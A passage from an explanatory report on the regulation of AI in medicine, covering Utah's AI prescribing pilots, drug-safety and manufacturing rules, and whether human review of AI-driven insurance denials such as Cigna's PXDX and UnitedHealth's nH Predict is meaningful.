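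These are sensible rules, but they came four months after the launch and partly in response to public comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. This supports the Board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

### New pilots and proposed laws

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots and agreements allowing two large health systems to test AI tools. The company August AI will run a second renewal service. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state changed the design in light of the Doctronic pilot, adding outside evaluators, better links to medical records, stronger accountability for the company and a formula for judging which prescriptions are too risky. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems.

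Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals by allowing software to issue first-time prescriptions. According to Holland & Knight, the software scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles and selects a cream or other topical drug from a restricted list. In the first phase, two doctors check every prescription before it goes out. In the second phase, they check every prescription afterwards, and in the last phase they check at least 10%.

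Nolla's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, has pass marks. To move on, its software must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's results would have failed the first test if the state counted only agreement with the first doctor (91%) but passed if it counted agreement with either doctor (97%), so the rule needs to specify whose agreement counts. If the software passes the second test with only 30 hard-stop patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

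Other states may follow Utah. Arizona and Texas have similar sandboxes, and Wyoming has been preparing one. Doctronic's founders have talked to officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator behind Utah's program, says he has discussed a federal version with people in Washington. About 40 states have passed laws on how far clinicians may use AI in patient care, by Holland & Knight's count.

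The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, Representative David Schweikert's bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, provided that the state concerned permits it and FDA gives some form of authorisation. In one respect this is stricter than Utah's approach, which lets a company begin with the state's agreement alone.

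## AI in drug safety reporting and manufacturing

Drug companies and regulators were using software to sort reports of harm long before anyone allowed software to renew prescriptions. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) dates the first simple systems to the late 1990s. It also describes a regulator, evidently the FDA, that now receives about 8,000 reports a day.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) is a Geneva-based body whose reports have shaped *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines for safety, since the 1980s. Regulators, companies and academics wrote this report jointly. It isn't binding, and it sets out principles because the group expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly.

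### From a report of harm to the regulator

Suppose a doctor emails AstraZeneca that a patient on Baxfendy collapsed and spent two nights in hospital. The table shows how a company might divide the work of handling that report. It combines several of CIOMS's examples with some inference, because most companies use vendors' software and publish little about it.

| Step | What software can do | Usual degree of influence |
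|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Find reports in journals, translate them, sort them by urgency | Mixed |
| Duplicate check | Match reports of the same event | Automation in large databases |
| Extraction of facts | Fill in the database fields | Augmentation, with a person checking each case |
| Coding | Choose standard medical terms | Mostly automation |
| Seriousness | Propose a classification | Augmentation |
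| Causation | Estimate whether the drug was responsible | Support or augmentation, with a medical expert deciding |
| Reporting | Work out the deadline and send the file | Automation, following people's earlier decisions |

CIOMS bases the amount of human oversight on how much harm an error could do and whether the software acts alone. Matching and coding safety reports is repetitive work, and a single mistake rarely harms anyone. Judging whether a drug caused an event takes medical knowledge that the safety report may not contain.

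### Duplicates, facts and codes

The doctor, the patient and the company may each report the same collapse to FDA. If FDA counted it three times, the link between Baxfendy and collapses would look stronger than it is. But duplicates are hard to find in a large database. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of a million reports have one duplicate each, two reports picked at random have a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates. Even a program that wrongly matched only 1 in 100,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 100 false matches for every true one.

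FDA's program for finding duplicate reports discards pairs that are clearly different, then scores the rest for similarity. It groups the reports that score above a threshold and picks one to represent each group. The others drop out of the statistics that FDA uses to look for new side effects. In an early test, the matching method found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. Of the matches it made, 95% and 100%, respectively, were correct. Later versions did well enough for FDA to run the program on all its reports, more than 30 million by July 2025.

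Nobody can review matches on that scale. Staff who study a particular set of cases can see the suggested duplicates and correct them, but nobody checks the matches used in the statistics. CIOMS acknowledges that the agency had no solid quality assurance plan for this yet, and that nobody had studied how removing duplicates affects the search for new side effects. The second gap seems worrying because, while a missed duplicate mostly adds noise, a false match could merge the reports of two patients whose livers failed on the same drug, which matters if FDA has only four such reports.

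One company tested how well GPT-4 extracted data from studies, journals and documents from patient support programmes (services for people taking its drugs). The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, of which staff corrected 2.4. Using it saved about 20 minutes a case, or 39% of the time. These are good results for a 2023 model, and a current one would probably do better. But if the errors were spread randomly across cases, only about one case in 11 would have none. The test involved only four staff, and the error count excludes any they missed.

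The model's agreement with the correct answers ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies, but from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes. Which fields are wrong matters more than how many, because an error in the patient's weight may do no harm, while leaving out "two nights in hospital" makes a serious case look minor.

Another company has used an AI translator for incoming reports since 2021. It reduced the work of translating from Portuguese by about 30%, and the company then added five more languages. Fewer than 10% of translations now need correcting, but a person still checks every one. The company is considering checking only a sample, which would turn augmentation into automation with retrospective review. As evidence of good performance builds up, CIOMS accepts gradual reductions in human checking like this one, but it warns that people miss rare errors more often than common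 ones.

Coding replaces the doctor's words with a term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that drug regulators use. CIOMS thinks this needs little human involvement, and the World Health Organization's global database already codes drug names automatically. But coding still takes some judgement. "Collapsed" might be coded as fainting or cardiac arrest, and the choice could affect how everybody handles the case afterwards.

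### Judging whether the drug was responsible

To judge whether Baxfendy caused the collapse, a medical expert at the company considers when the patient took the drug, what else could explain the collapse, and whether she collapsed again after restarting it. This judgment can affect the reporting deadline. In the United States, the 15-day rule for serious and unexpected events covers a doctor's unprompted report whether or not the company thinks the drug caused the event, but it covers an event from a study only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

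CIOMS describes a model one company trained on 50,000 past cases and tested on 20,000 others. The model identified 90% of the events the company's experts had attributed to a drug. Of the events the model attributed to a drug, the experts had done the same for 78%. Its developers based it on a decision tree they had worked out with drug safety doctors, so it can show the reasons for its answer.

These figures measure agreement with past judgments, not whether the drug caused the harm. Experts often disagree about causation, and if the company's doctors had tended to understate its drugs' role, the model would have learned to do the same. The model also treats an event's presence in the labelling as evidence that the drug was responsible. That makes sense for known side effects, but it may make the model less likely to attribute a new one to the drug, and new side effects are what safety staff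 most need to find. A doctor could use the model to decide which cases to read first, but it seems a poor basis for closing them.

### A missed serious case or a false alarm

Seriousness is easier to judge because the law lists most of the criteria. A company might therefore want software to clear non-serious cases without human review. Whether that is wise depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

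Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1,000 are serious. The software clears the cases it considers minor and sends the rest to a person. A false alarm wastes $50 of staff time. A missed serious case costs $5,000 on average, allowing for the late report, the investigation, and a small chance that other patients come to harm. (All these figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Serious cases missed | False alarms | Cost of errors |
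|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: catches 95% of serious cases and clears 95% of minor ones | 50 | 450 | $272,500 |
| Cautious: catches 99.5% of serious cases and clears 70% of minor ones | 5 | 2,700 | $160,000 |
| A person reads everything and misses nothing | 0 | 9,000 | $450,000 |

The cautious setting classifies only 73% of cases correctly, compared with 95% for the balanced setting, but it costs less as long as missing a serious case costs more than 50 times as much as a false alarm. Having a person read every case would be worth the money only if each missed case cost more than $63,000, and real reviewers also miss some.

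The same costs give a rule for individual cases. If *p* is the chance that a case is serious, a person should read it whenever

*p* × $5,000 > (1 − *p*) × $50

which is whenever *p* is above about 1%. Software that passed on only the cases it thought more likely serious than not would be far too relaxed.

A company buying such software also has to check how the developer tested it. CIOMS warns that developers often add extra examples of rare events to their test data, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. If half the test cases were serious, 77% of the cautious setting's alarms would be right, but only 27% would be right in the company's real work, where one report in ten is serious.

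The $5,000 average covers a wide range. Most late reports change nothing, but one could be the first sign of a fatal reaction to a drug that thousands of people take. If a program starts missing serious cases, CIOMS suggests, as one remedy, that staff review every case the program classifies as non-serious until they understand the problem.

### How FDA would judge a model

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. As CIOMS summarises the framework, a company would take seven steps:

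1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define its *context of use*, including what other information people will use alongside its output.
3. Assess the risk of using the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 rises with *model influence*, which is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and with *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. FDA wants companies to rate the two separately.

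A camera system could check bottles of Baxfendy's pink 1 mg tablets for yellow 2 mg tablets. The consequence of a mix-up is serious however the company uses the camera. If the camera is the only check, its influence is also high. If the company also weighs the tablets and tests samples from the finished bottles, the camera's influence is lower, and FDA would presumably accept less evidence about the camera.

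By this definition, a company lowers a model's influence by adding evidence, and requiring another signature does not necessarily add any. A safety assessor who reads only the software's summary of a case has no independent information, so the summary still largely determines the decision. Reading the doctor's original email would give the assessor some independent information.

The framework does not cover drug discovery or uses of AI that only make operations more efficient. Report-sorting software that affects which cases FDA hears about within 15 days does more than improve efficiency, even if a company describes it as an efficiency measure.

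FDA's framework is still a non-binding draft, and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 18 October 2026.

### Europe's draft rules for factories

European regulators have proposed stricter limits on AI in manufacturing. They would add an AI annex to their guide to *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), the standards for making medicines consistently and safely. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on the annex on 7 July 2025. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of inspection authorities.

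PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Companies should not use any of the following in them:

- **Models that keep learning during use.** A company tests a model at one point in time, and the results may no longer apply once it has changed.
- **Models whose outputs vary.** The same photograph of a tablet must always get the same answer.
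- **Generative AI and large language models.** For non-critical work, companies may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

This leaves fixed models that always give the same output for the same input, such as most systems that inspect tablets by camera. Under the draft, such a model may automate a critical step if the company has tested it properly. It must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company must measure how many defects its human inspectors miss before replacing them. The test data must be new to the model, and its developers should not have seen them. During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision so that experts can check whether those features were relevant. The company should consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

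The draft's rules on human review apply when the model only informs a person's decision and the company has therefore tested it less thoroughly. The company must describe what the operator is responsible for, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for manual work, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review or test every output. A company can therefore rely on a person to make up for weaker testing only if it has evidence that the person is doing the job well, which seems reasonable given how often clinicians follow wrong suggestions.

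The ban on language models is harder to defend. It follows from the rule against varying outputs, but CIOMS points out that some older language models used for sorting text always give the same output for the same input. A consistent model can also make the same mistake every time. CIOMS would judge a variable model by its use and by the harm that variation could cause. It would also allow models that keep learning, with monitoring and retesting. But its advice covers drug safety work, where people can often correct a record later, whereas a manufacturing error may be found only after a patient has taken a badly made tablet.

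Many respondents to the consultation also opposed a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. GMP Publishing also reported that EMA was reconsidering the exclusion and had called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

Annex 22 is not final. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still describes the 2025 text as a consultation draft. According to the software vendor Scilife, companies have to follow the existing rules, which do not single out AI, until a final version takes effect. The main one is Annex 11, on computerised systems.

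### Who releases the batch

A person decides whether a batch can leave the factory, even if a camera has accepted every tablet. EU law requires a manufacturer to have at least one *qualified person*, with a relevant scientific degree and practical experience, who certifies that each batch meets the legal requirements and the terms of the drug's approval. If the company records the certification in a computer system, Annex 11 requires the system to accept it only from a qualified person. Annex 22 contains no rule on batch release, so it would not change this duty.

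One reason to keep a person in this role is accountability. The qualified person may have to stop a batch that the company badly wants to sell, and authorities can act against someone who neglects that duty. They can't threaten a program with the loss of its licence or career. If nobody had to certify the batch, a failure could lead to a dispute between the manufacturer and its software supplier over who was responsible.

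The decision itself is also a poor fit for the kind of model the draft allows, because a company must describe in advance all the common and rare variations in the data the model will receive. That is feasible for photographs of tablets, but the qualified person may have to weigh a power cut during drying, a late delivery from a new supplier and a laboratory result that is unusual but within limits. Nobody can list every combination of such events beforehand.

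AI can still influence the release a good deal. Software might summarise a thousand pages of production records for the qualified person and omit a power cut. Under the draft, writing such a summary would probably count as a critical use, which would rule out a language model, even though a human signs at the end.

In the United States, the quality control unit releases batches, and the law does not require a named individual with set qualifications to do so. The practical result is similar, since FDA also insisted on clearance by a person in its warning letter to Purolea.

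### Joint principles and planned guidance

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists ten principles agreed by FDA and EMA, the *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* of January 2026. The principles cover a medicine's whole life cycle, including manufacturing and safety monitoring. Like FDA's draft framework, they include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. They are not binding, and they are too general to settle whether a factory may use a language model for critical work.

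FDA's drug centre plans to issue more specific guidance. It put AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing on its guidance agenda in February 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). It later added guidance on checking AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical studies, and on submitting safety reports electronically (RAPS, *CDER plans new guidance on AI electronic safety report submissions and more*). For now, the letter to Purolea is probably the clearest indication American manufacturers have of what FDA expects when they use AI agents.

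## What makes human review more than a formality

FDA told Purolea that a person must clear anything an AI agent produces, and European inspectors want drug makers who rely on a human check to have evidence that it works. American health insurers have argued about human review for longer, partly in court. When an insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another clinician generally has to make that decision, so if software influenced it, what the clinician did before signing matters a lot.

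Review is meaningful if it would probably have changed the outcome had the software been wrong. For that, the reviewer needs:

- **Information beyond the AI's output**, such as the patient's record or a letter from the treating doctor. Someone who reads only the software's summary can check whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true.
- **Competence** in the medical question at issue. An eye surgeon may be a poor judge of whether a stroke patient can manage the stairs at home.
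- **Time** to read the information and think about it.
- **Authority to refuse** the software's recommendation without first having to persuade a manager.
- **No penalty for refusing.** A penalty can be a lost bonus, a complaint about low productivity, or just a long form to fill in after every disagreement.

One missing condition can make the others useless. For example, a specialist who has the full record but only 15 seconds to read it can't review a decision much better than a clerk could.

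### Cigna's bulk refusals

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system that the insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. The system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the test or procedure the patient received. Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

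Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Patients then sued in California, alleging that Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough and fair review of each claim (The Hospitalist). On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court has not granted the request, and the allegations remain unproven.

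Despite the speed, most of the refusals may have been right if Cigna's matching rules were good. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim adds nothing to the rules, so if the reporting is correct, the process was automation in practice, even if it was described as augmentation. Some of these claims may have needed no medical judgment, for instance if a clinic had typed the wrong code. An insurer could automatically return those for correction without putting a doctor's name on a refusal.

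### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth is in a dispute over software whose influence is harder to see. The company sells private Medicare Advantage plans, which provide Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, these plans pay for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled care every day, and UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether the patient still does. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long the stay should last by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

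Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors.

UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve coverage but not refuse it, and about 122 doctors who make the refusals without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to next review whether the patient still qualifies.

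This is one side's account. Even if all of it is true, the software still has some influence, because a patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage a week earlier than a similar patient reviewed on day 24. The doctor could judge both cases fairly and independently without knowing that the software helped choose the dates.

The best-known claims about nH Predict have very different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
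|---|---|
| The software refused care in place of doctors | Alleged in the lawsuit, denied by UnitedHealth, not yet decided |
| 90% of its refusals were wrong | Alleged, based only on refusals that patients appealed |
| In 2023 naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length or risk discipline | Reported from internal documents, not a court finding |
| UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled | Finding of a 2024 Senate staff report, which the court has cited |

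According to the complaint, patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were right. The 90% is not the software's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because of a document that was missing the first time. Still, such a high reversal rate is a bad sign about the first review.

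The Senate finding can't show whether naviHealth's staff, procedures or software caused the later rise in refusals, because UnitedHealth brought in all three at the same time, in July 2019.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law blocked most of the patients' claims (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). Two claims based on the insurance contract survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated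 and paid its care coordinators and what its internal AI Review Board did, but not the software's source code. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The case against UnitedHealth Group is still open. In May, Elkins expected it to be ready for trial around December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved one deadline and told the parties to renegotiate others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied all liability (*Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint*, 2026). Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Judging by a *Scheduling Order* (2026) from July, that suit has also not reached a decision on whether the patients can sue as a group.

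### Does approval by a person make a system safe?

UnitedHealth's defence is that doctors make every refusal, and companies in many fields say something similar about their AI. The general argument is that a person approves every decision, so the system is safe. It needs five premises:

1. Every decision reaches a person.
2. The person can recognise a wrong decision.
3. The person looks closely enough to do so.
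4. The person rejects the decisions they recognise as wrong.
5. The mistakes that remain are few enough to accept.

Many decisions never reach a human reviewer because people tend to count only the final one as a decision. Software also makes a decision when it sets a review date or puts a request at the bottom of a queue. In Utah's renewal pilot, a smudged label can end a patient's request without any doctor hearing of it.

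Experiments on over-reliance provide the best evidence on whether people recognise wrong decisions, and the results are mixed. Dermatologists who had already found the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when a language model disagreed. Insurers' doctors might do worse, because they can't examine the patient and may depend on a file that the software has summarised.

How closely reviewers check an AI's recommendation depends on their workload, and Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per case is an extreme example. Their employer mostly determines whether they reject a recommendation they know is wrong. If naviHealth did threaten to discipline staff who strayed from the predicted length of stay, a coordinator who saw that a patient needed another week would still have had a strong reason not to approve it.

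The last premise can be checked with arithmetic:

errors that pass = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Cases | Error rate | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software, alert reviewers | 10,000 | 4% | 70% | 120 |
| Better software, equally alert reviewers | 10,000 | 2% | 70% | 60 |
| Better software, reviewers who have come to trust it | 10,000 | 2% | 35% | 130 |
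| Better software, alert reviewers, ten times the cases | 100,000 | 2% | 70% | 600 |

Halving the software's error rate does not help here if reviewers catch half as many of its mistakes. If the quality of review stays the same, more cases also mean more harm, and handling more cases is often the main reason to buy such software.

Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones, which the formula leaves out. In the third row, they catch 70 mistakes. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 new mistakes, and the patients would be better off without the review. Review is more likely to do net harm as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to change wrongly. An insurer can avoid the worst of these errors by letting reviewers overturn proposed refusals but not proposed approvals.

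### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued more broadly against relying on human approval. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, mostly laws and proposed laws. The weakest restrict only decisions made "solely" by software. Others require that officials be free to depart from its output, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input.

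Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable as a result. Instead of having to show that its algorithm is fit for use, a government can point to the official who signs off each case, and that official gets the blame when something goes wrong. An oversight rule could therefore leave people worse off if the algorithm would have been rejected without the rule.

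He proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

The evidence has arguably improved, at least in medicine. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with no more false alarms, and Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with an AI tool checking their notes. These trials are the kind of evidence Green wants, but they compare clinicians using AI with the old way of working. His claim that people are bad at catching the algorithm's mistakes can be true even when clinicians do better with AI overall.

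Besides catching statistical errors, reviewers can use information that isn't in the database. A patient's daughter may explain on the phone, for example, that she can't lift her father out of bed. A reviewer can act on that even if they are very bad at judging whether a prediction of 17 days is accurate. Green accepts that individual cases call for discretion, but argues that a rule requiring a signature doesn't create the conditions for using it.

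Institutional approval happens before the algorithm goes into use, so it can't help the one patient in a hundred whose case the algorithm gets wrong. That patient needs somebody who can look at the case. Green doesn't propose abolishing human review, so it can be combined with institutional approval. His most useful point is probably about the burden of proof. Whoever relies on human review to justify using an algorithm should have to show that the reviewers catch its mistakes, for instance by planting wrong recommendations in a test.

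### State laws on refusals

Private insurers don't need public approval for their software, but states have started to regulate how they refuse care. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also bars software from basing its decision solely on data about other patients, a rule that seems aimed at tools that work like nH Predict.

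California's law deals with information, competence and authority. It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't stop an insurer from rewarding reviewers who agree with the software.

Later laws draw the line in different places:

- Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, stops insurers from using AI as the *sole* basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. An insurer might satisfy that with one click by a doctor.
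- Texas has, since September 2025, prohibited the use of an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". This is much stricter, though it may be hard to say when software that summarised the file has partly made the decision.
- Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

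Arizona's wording comes closest to describing what the reviewer has to do, but proving a violation would still require logs of what the doctor opened and for how long.

These laws mostly restrict automated refusals and leave insurers fairly free to automate approvals. That makes sense when a wrong approval mainly costs money and a wrong refusal can leave somebody without care. But if software approves the easy requests, doctors see only those it did not approve. They may start to suspect a request just because it reached them, even if the software has made no recommendation about it.

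State insurance law also generally can't regulate plans that large employers fund themselves. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, which is why the Lokken case depends on a contract.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly through the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), seldom required approval before treatment until January 2026. CMS then began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which six companies use AI to review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). It was a response to a real problem, as Medicare's spending on one of the 13, skin substitutes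 for wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

Under WISeR, CMS requires clinicians to validate the software's determinations, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. But it pays each company a share of the savings from care that the company refuses, so the company loses money when its reviewer approves a request, even if the reviewer's own pay does not change. CMS has also said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or a high rate of appeals, as HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports. The penalties help, but they work poorly if few patients appeal, and data from Medicare Advantage suggest that few do. In 2023 patients there appealed only about 12% of refusals, although more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

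Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent results in *JAMA* on 26 October 2026, comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and visits for the other treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall.

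Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the other states had no comparable approval requirement, with or without software. Some patients may have been refused, some may have been waiting for an answer, and some doctors may have stopped requesting approval. To find out whether the human reviewers make a difference, CMS could give a random sample of refused requests to outside doctors who see the full record but not the software's output.

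The available reports on the pilot's operation are not encouraging. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and received about 1,800 pages. According to TechTarget, they show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies to explain their performance or submit plans to correct it. The problems included delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, which handles Washington, to submit a corrective plan for missing deadlines to review requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. An Oklahoma rancher told KFF Health News, in an article carried by CBS News, that he had spent ten hours traveling for an injection that used to take one trip.

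These failures are easier to establish than wrongful refusals, and they also matter for human review. If a faulty portal holds up a request for a month, the patient goes a month without treatment even though no clinician has refused the request.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Texas officials estimated only 62% of requests won approval at the first attempt. Cohere Health, the company responsible, said its technology automates approvals and never refuses care. Both statements can be true. The remaining 38% may include requests with incomplete paperwork as well as medical refusals, and without a breakdown the figure is of little use for judging how well people review those requests.

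WISeR is the kind of government algorithm that Green wrote about, and CMS skipped something like his second stage. Fu (2026) reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot over the summer but lost on a party-line vote. CMS plans to add more services and to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves.

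### Human oversight in European law

The EU AI Act describes in more detail what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
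- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of the conditions for meaningful review, although neither explicitly mentions the time reviewers need or protects them from being penalised for disagreeing.

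Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so automation with good monitoring can comply. It also doesn't require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Making people aware of automation bias is a weak measure by itself, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model gave them wrong answers.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and they now have two start dates. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The list includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare benefits, and software that assesses risks and sets prices for health insurance.

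The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. AI in a device is generally high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, which usually means class IIa or above. Device makers had hoped to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that medical technology received no exemption. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, explains that the Act's requirements will apply to devices directly.

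Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Solely automated decisions based on health data require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

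Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human involvement is only a token gesture, such as an employee clicking on each result. The guidelines require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only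 the bank's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to her, and the bank would not have been able to.

The case was about credit, so applying it to medicine is an inference. In the earlier example, a clinic's nurses stop a patient's drug whenever a company's risk score passes 20%. If the nurses follow the rule nearly every time, a court could treat the score as the decision. If doctors regularly weigh the score against the patient's record and often depart from it, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. To find out whether it applies, the company may have to ask its customers how they use the score.

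### Checking after the decision

When software acts first and people check later, the review can't prevent the mistakes it finds, but it can show how often the software goes wrong and give the clinic a reason to stop using it. Most clinics would check only a sample, as Utah plans to do in the last phase of its pilot.

If a clinic checks a random 10% of decisions, it has a 90% chance of missing any given error. With *k* errors, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The last column assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see.

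| Errors among all decisions | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that a reviewer recognises at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

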